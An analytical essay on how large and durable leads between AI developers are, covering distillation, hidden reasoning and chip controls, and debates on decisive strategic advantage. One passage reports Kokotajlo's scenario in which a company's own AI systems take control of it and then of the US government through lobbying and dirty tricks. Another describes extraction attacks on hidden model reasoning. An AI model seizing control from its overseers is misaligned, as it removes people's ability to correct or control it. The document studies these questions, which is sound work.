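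The margins may also be shrinking because of the questions voters ask. If most voters ask questions that several models answer well, the ratings will converge even if the gap between the models on hard problems is widening. Raman and colleagues caution that their data don't show that competition on leaderboards caused the convergence.

### Thirteen months expected, six and a half observed

The best-known estimate of how much copying helps comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on the past relation between compute and ability, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about half as long. The institute estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that copying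 through distillation accounts for the 6.5-month difference. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

At the same rate, a twofold edge is worth a little over three months, close to the figure from the scaling law. The arithmetic behind the expected 13 months is therefore plausible, but the estimate depends on followers turning chips into ability as well as leaders do, which is not true of the American companies in the table above. Meta trailed by about twice as long as its compute implied, even though it faced no export controls. If companies differ that much in skill, Chinese developers' good use of their chips may explain part of the missing 6.5 months.

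The size of the missing part is also uncertain. If ChinaTalk is right that the true gap is about nine months, copying needs to account for only four months. ChinaTalk thinks copying is worth slightly more than 6.5 months in a broad sense, which includes buying data late and cheaply, picking up research gossip and sometimes stealing.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distill other companies' models, and he acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result. This suggests that distillation makes more than a small difference, though one company's experience can't show how many months it saves.

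### Closing the channels

American companies can defend against copying by releasing models later. ChinaTalk calculates that if copying is worth six months to Chinese developers, and American companies hold each model back six months longer, the Chinese developers lose about as much as they would gain from the delay in American sales. The true gap in ability might stay the same or even grow.

Hiding the reasoning is less costly. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer show their models' full reasoning, and both use software to detect attempts to extract it. In OpenAI's tests, attackers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to less than 1 percent. Anthropic reports that its new measures have cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, but may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue.

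Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' questions and answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers have to see the edits an agent makes and the commands it runs on their computers. A rival can copy those actions, check the results automatically and continue with its own reinforcement learning.

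Chip controls work when governments enforce them. After Malaysia began requiring export permits, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. On November 16, 2026, Washington announced further limits, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. Zhipu AI has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips.

None of this has much effect on a small lead between two American companies. Chip controls don't apply to them, and a rival a month behind depends little on distillation. Secrecy about research matters more when the gap is that small, because a leaked idea can save a rival the month it needs to catch up.

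### Anthropic's forecast and the Chinese reply

The strongest claims about what closing these channels could achieve come from Anthropic, which would profit because the measures it proposes would hurt companies that undercut its prices. In *2028*, an essay published in May 2026, Anthropic asks the US government to stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese access to foreign data centres and punish large-scale distillation. It thinks these measures might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also describes a 2028 without them, in which Chinese models are only a few months behind and spread around the world because they are cheap.

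The lower end of the forecast is reasonable. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute. If a 16-fold edge is worth 13 months, an 11-fold edge is worth about 11 months. At that rate, a 24-month lead would require roughly 170 times China's compute. Anthropic expects the rest of the lead to come from feedback, as more compute yields better algorithms and AI takes over more of the research. This would require the software feedback loop to widen leads in time as well as in capability.

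In July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation. Chinese researchers also point out that American companies built their own models on text they took freely from the internet. A Fudan University memo notes that Anthropic also used its February accusation to argue for chip controls.

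Some Chinese developers worry instead that copying works too well to give up. Zhang reportedly told ByteDance's staff that distillation would let them keep closing the gap with the leaders, but that they would find it difficult to surpass them that way. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had warned in 2024 that China would always be a follower unless it learned to do original work. Researchers at Chinese companies add that AI able to build its own successors may depend on sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation may never have built.

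## Whether being ahead turns into lasting dominance

A rival that catches up by copying may still be a few months behind when the leader reaches transformative AI. Researchers have long debated how much those months would matter, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom was writing about decisive strategic advantage by 2014.

People associate Bostrom and Yudkowsky with a scenario in which one project builds one AI, which improves itself so fast that nobody else can stop it. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about this in 2008, expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, so no single project could outpace the rest of the world. Christiano's view is closer to Hanson's. He expects something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

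### Thirty years of progress in a few months

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's forecast but argued that it still leaves at least a 30 percent chance that one project could take over the world if it chose to.

Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had about a 90 percent chance of beating the combined forces of the whole world 30 years earlier, the same edge as a chess player rated 400 points above an opponent. His example is Germany in 1939 against the world of 1910. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, adds the example of the Gulf War in *Situational Awareness* (2024). A coalition whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost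 292 people, while Iraq lost tens of thousands.

If a 30-year lead was enough in the past, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Kokotajlo thought that a one-year lead was normal for technology projects.

Kokotajlo argued that one project could stay ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. It would only have to keep its own discoveries private. It could then combine them with everything the rest of the world publishes, while its rivals would have only the published work and their own secrets. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but secrets are much harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

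### Ideas and time

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in his argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the field finds 100 ideas a year, so the rival is one year behind. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the rival can find 100 ideas in about five weeks. The leader still has 100 ideas that the rival lacks, but its lead in time has shrunk by nine tenths.

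A team's lead in time doesn't shrink if each team produces all of its own progress. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. In this comparison, public research is a strong wind that pushes both cars at once. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks a lot.

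The analogy gives a simple formula. Let *L* be the time lead at the start, *m* the factor by which progress speeds up, and *s* the share of the speed-up that comes from each team's own private research. The lead at the end is

*L* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *m*).

The table applies this to a leader that starts one year ahead. The last row gives the lead that Kokotajlo's original argument requires, 30 years divided by *m*.

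| Share of the speed-up from private research | Lead after a 10-fold speed-up | Lead after a 100-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 10% | 10 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 30% | 19 weeks | 16 weeks |
| All | 1 year | 1 year |
| Lead needed for dominance | 3 years | 16 weeks |

A one-year lead is never enough with a tenfold speed-up, but with a 100-fold speed-up it is just enough if private research accounts for 30 percent. This second result fits Kokotajlo's own guess that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage.

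Small leads in compute are much less likely to turn into lasting dominance. A 20 percent edge puts a team about one month ahead. Even if each team did all its research in private, progress would have to become 360 times as fast for that month to equal 30 years of progress at the earlier pace. A threefold edge, which puts a team roughly six months ahead, would equal 30 years after a 100-fold speed-up if at least 60 percent of the speed-up came from private research.

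The 30-year rule is the weakest part of the calculation. Kokotajlo inferred it from wars between countries, which had factories and armies to use their inventions. A company that travelled 30 years into the past would have better technology than anyone else, but no army. He also guessed that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion to how much progress speeds up. He stands by that guess, but now thinks that leads shrink by default when many teams share in the progress.

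Copying might not speed up as much as research, which would help the leader. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* (Davidson, 2025) argues that people reverse-engineer a rival's products at human speed, however fast the rival's AI invents new ones. Davidson replies that followers would have AI too, so their copying would also speed up. The commenter accepts this for followers with equally good AI, but not for those six months behind.

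Davidson estimates that in a very fast software feedback loop, a six-month lead could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. At that rate, a one-month lead would mean a tenfold difference, or about a year of progress at the pace of the mid-2020s. A company one month behind would have clearly weaker AI than the leader, but it could still use its own AI to study the leader's products.

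### Trade, companies and states

Christiano's main reply to the 2019 argument was that a project that hoards its inventions will earn less and fall behind those that sell them. Companies let others use their technology because others pay for it, and they spend the income on developing more. A project that hoards has less to spend on compute. This disadvantage grows when the economy is booming, because investors who could afford to support the project one year may be poor compared with its competitors' backers three years later.

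Kokotajlo answered that the project needs to survive for only a few years, and AI companies have often gone that long without a profit. A government could support it for longer by taxing the rest of the booming economy. A company can also sell the use of a model without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, although distillation makes this harder with language models.

Part of the disagreement is about where progress comes from. Kokotajlo thought AI research depended on rare, talented people talking face to face, which a company can keep private. Christiano put more weight on compute, energy and data, which a project has to buy from the rest of the world. Developers now spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, so Christiano's view fits today's companies better. It could fit less well if AI systems took over the research and one company's systems were much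 better than its competitors'.

Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He doubted a company could do the same. A company with more compute than all others combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, and he would call that a coalition of states rather than a project.

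Kokotajlo answered that small organizations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government rather than fighting it, using lobbying and activism that the company's technology makes more effective, and perhaps some dirty tricks. He usually also imagines that the company's own AI systems have already taken control of the company.

This makes dominance easier to achieve, because the company no longer needs an army. But rivals with AI nearly as good would be competing with it for influence, and they would have strong reason to warn the government. A one-month lead would matter most if the leader's officials or AI systems already had access to the government and the rivals' did not.

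Davidson looks at a slower route, in which the leader outgrows everyone else. Suppose one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year. The larger one is 14 years ahead. If both later follow the same accelerating path until they double every two years, the 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. For a one-month lead to have the same effect, economies would have to double about every four days.

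Trade weakens this argument for countries too. If a country with a quarter of world output stops trading, the rest of the world can keep trading and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that to dominate, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output and would have to stop its technology from spreading. He considers the second condition harder to meet. For example, American companies would earn a lot by using their AI in German factories, and the new robots would then be in Germany.

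Davidson thinks it is unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to build more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than everyone else has, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would pass the total in nine months. If it had only one month before a rival caught up, it would have to double its capital every three and a half days. Davidson originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. He later thought faster doubling more plausible, because the software feedback loop might have finished by then.

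### When a rival gives up

A leader can also end up without competitors because its rivals stop trying. Economists have studied this in patent races, where the first company to make a discovery gets most of the reward.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), start with two firms whose chance of making a discovery depends on how long each has been doing research. Research costs *c* a year, the patent is worth *V*, and a firm with experience *w* has a chance μ(*w*) per year of making the discovery. Its expected profit per year is therefore

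μ(*w*) × *V* − *c*,

which is negative at first and positive once the firm has enough experience. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research from start to finish, but not for two.

If one firm starts a day earlier and both continue, the early firm is the first to reach the point where staying in the race is profitable even against a competitor. It will never quit after that, so the late firm can expect only losses and has to leave. The late firm foresees this and never starts. The early firm therefore wins the whole market with a one-day lead, even though the late firm would have had almost an even chance of making the discovery if both had continued.

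The result depends on the late firm being unable to get ahead in experience. Fudenberg and colleagues show that the result can fail if research has two stages, because a late firm that is lucky in the first stage can reach the second before the leader does. The leader may then quit instead.

A small lead can also fail to secure dominance if firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay. Suppose the patent is worth 10, and in each period a firm can take one step at a cost of 1 or two steps at a cost of 3. The leader has one step left and its rival has two. If the leader saves money by taking one step, the rival can take two and draw level, which gives it a 50% chance of winning the patent. If the leader takes two steps, the rival wastes the 3 it spent.

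Either firm would do worse if the other could predict its move, so in equilibrium both randomize. The leader takes the cheap single step 60 percent of the time, and the rival quits 60 percent of the time. But a rival two or more steps behind always quits. If the firms learn about each other's progress twice as quickly, the gap that makes a rival quit is half as large.

AI development currently looks more like the races in which followers can leap ahead. OpenAI's work on reasoning was a new stage that rivals could have reached first, and Anthropic took the record on Epoch AI's index after starting the year with fewer chips. Companies also hide their progress from one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this in its model of AI races, where a company's internal capabilities become visible to others, and start to earn money, only after a delay. Copying, which the 1983 models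 leave out, makes it even easier to stay in the race.

A patent also goes to only one firm, whereas several AI companies have large revenues at the same time, so being second can still make money. A government that fears for its security may fund a developer that expects to lose money. In the model with delays, a bigger prize makes both firms try harder and keeps the follower in the race for longer, so the enormous value of transformative AI is a reason to expect rivals to keep competing.

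That could change if the next generation of AI cost so much that investors would fund only one developer, or if they came to believe that the first company to automate its research could never be overtaken. A small lead might then drive a rival out before anyone had built transformative AI. In Fudenberg and colleagues' model, a rule that forced companies to reveal their progress immediately would also make followers give up sooner.

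### RAND's model of economic dominance

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the think tank RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead in AI starts to reinforce itself. His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality (*x*), how widely they use AI (*z*), hardware (*h*) and, in some versions, other capital. The gaps are logarithms, so zero means the two are level and 0.18 means the leader is about 20 percent ahead.

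Once the head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change at these rates:

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z*

change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*

A negative λ means a gap tends to close by itself, for instance because the follower copies the leader. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps build better AI. β measures how much an economy's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI increase its use.

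In the model, the two gaps close if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is larger than βρ. Otherwise they usually keep growing. In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. Then λ₁λ₂ is 0.0625 and βρ is only 0.005, so the follower catches up. In another, both λs are −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. Each gap would close on its own, but λ₁λ₂ is only 0.04 and βρ is 0.81, so the gaps reinforce each other and grow.

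A hardware shortage slows the leader down by limiting how widely it can use its AI. But the leader's higher income also lets it buy more hardware than the follower can, so the shortage may end up protecting the leader.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded. The follower eventually caught up in about 20 percent. In the rest, the gap was growing, but after 20 years the leader's income was only about 1.3 times the follower's on average.

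The main driver was AI that improves AI, which was present in 96 percent of the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap. Nearly all the others depended on the leader spending its extra income on hardware, and only two depended on the data the leader gained from using its AI more widely.

A longer head start made extreme dominance more likely but hardly changed how often the follower caught up. This is because the equations are linear, so doubling the initial gap doubles it at every later date without changing whether it grows. In this model, a 20 percent lead grows under the same conditions as a threefold one but takes longer to matter. If λ₁ is 0.5, the highest value Sytsma used, and nothing else affects the gap, a 20 percent lead in AI quality takes six and a half years to become a hundredfold one. If λ₁ is 0.1, it takes 32 years.

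The percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities that an AI leader will dominate. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means more than 60 percent of his simulations assumed that a lead in AI quality helps the leader extend it. He derived the upper limit from Forethought's work on the software feedback loop, assuming that software progress becomes four times as fast, that half of it counts towards AI quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up never reaches the follower. Nobody has measured that last share, and it could be close to zero if rivals one month apart run the same loop.

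The model also describes economies, not companies, so it doesn't account for the suppliers, labour market and government that OpenAI and Anthropic share. It leaves out alliances and third countries, and it assumes that AI can do all human work and does what its owners want. Sytsma stresses in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the model measures income, not military power.

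In the model, followers have time to respond. The median simulation with self-improving AI took about ten years to reach the hundredfold gap, although some took only three. Sytsma also tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest version of this policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of cases with it. Weaker measures worked better if they came earlier.

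### What a few months are good for

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks people who want to win an AI race what they would do after winning. He imagines that the United States builds human-level AI a year before China, which then starts a crash program. The United States could hack the Chinese program, threaten air strikes, sell China a license, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. Gwern doubts that supporters of a race have chosen any of these. Asking the AI for a better plan doesn't help if its owner refuses to carry out any plan that would work.

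Gwern points to the atomic bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack Moscow before the Soviet Union had its own bomb, which might have preserved the American monopoly, but Gwern thinks this was never going to happen. Kokotajlo cites the four-year American lead as evidence that a lead can survive spies, but it is also evidence that a long lead in a very powerful weapon need not bring lasting dominance.

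A company with a short lead could try to use it to gain a more lasting advantage. Davidson suggests that the company might impress investors with demonstrations and buy up most of the available chips, lobby for regulations that favor it, or sabotage its rivals. Buying chips seems the most realistic option, but a month is only long enough to sign the contracts, and a rival that catches up before the chips arrive can bid for the next batch.

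Using a lead openly is also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that countries that fear domination will consider sabotage and even military attacks, and will steal the leader's model if they can. It adds that very advanced AI might defeat an opponent with today's AI but not one whose AI is only slightly behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a short lead could matter more, because if AI improves fast enough, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from ones far beyond human level. He thinks the better systems might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone. He is writing about the United States and China, which already have the armies and intelligence services to exploit such a lead.

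Aschenbrenner's other reason for wanting a lead is safety. A developer far enough ahead can use part of its lead to make sure it can control its AI, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point. He thinks a two-year lead leaves room for this but a two-month lead leaves no margin.

That may be slightly too pessimistic about short leads, because a developer can slow down without stopping. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a company with 20 percent more compute needs about eleven months to do what takes its rival twelve. If it also starts a month earlier, it can take thirteen months, spend about 29 percent of its compute on safety research throughout, and finish at the same time as its rival. A lead of this size can therefore support a serious safety program but not a six-month pause, and the program uses up the whole lead.

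If the safety work shows the company has to stop altogether, the company needs its rival to stop too. Kokotajlo hoped a responsible leader might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects, and Aschenbrenner wants America to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. Both plans depend on rivals believing they can't catch up. A company one month ahead would find that hard to prove, especially if it has kept its best model private.
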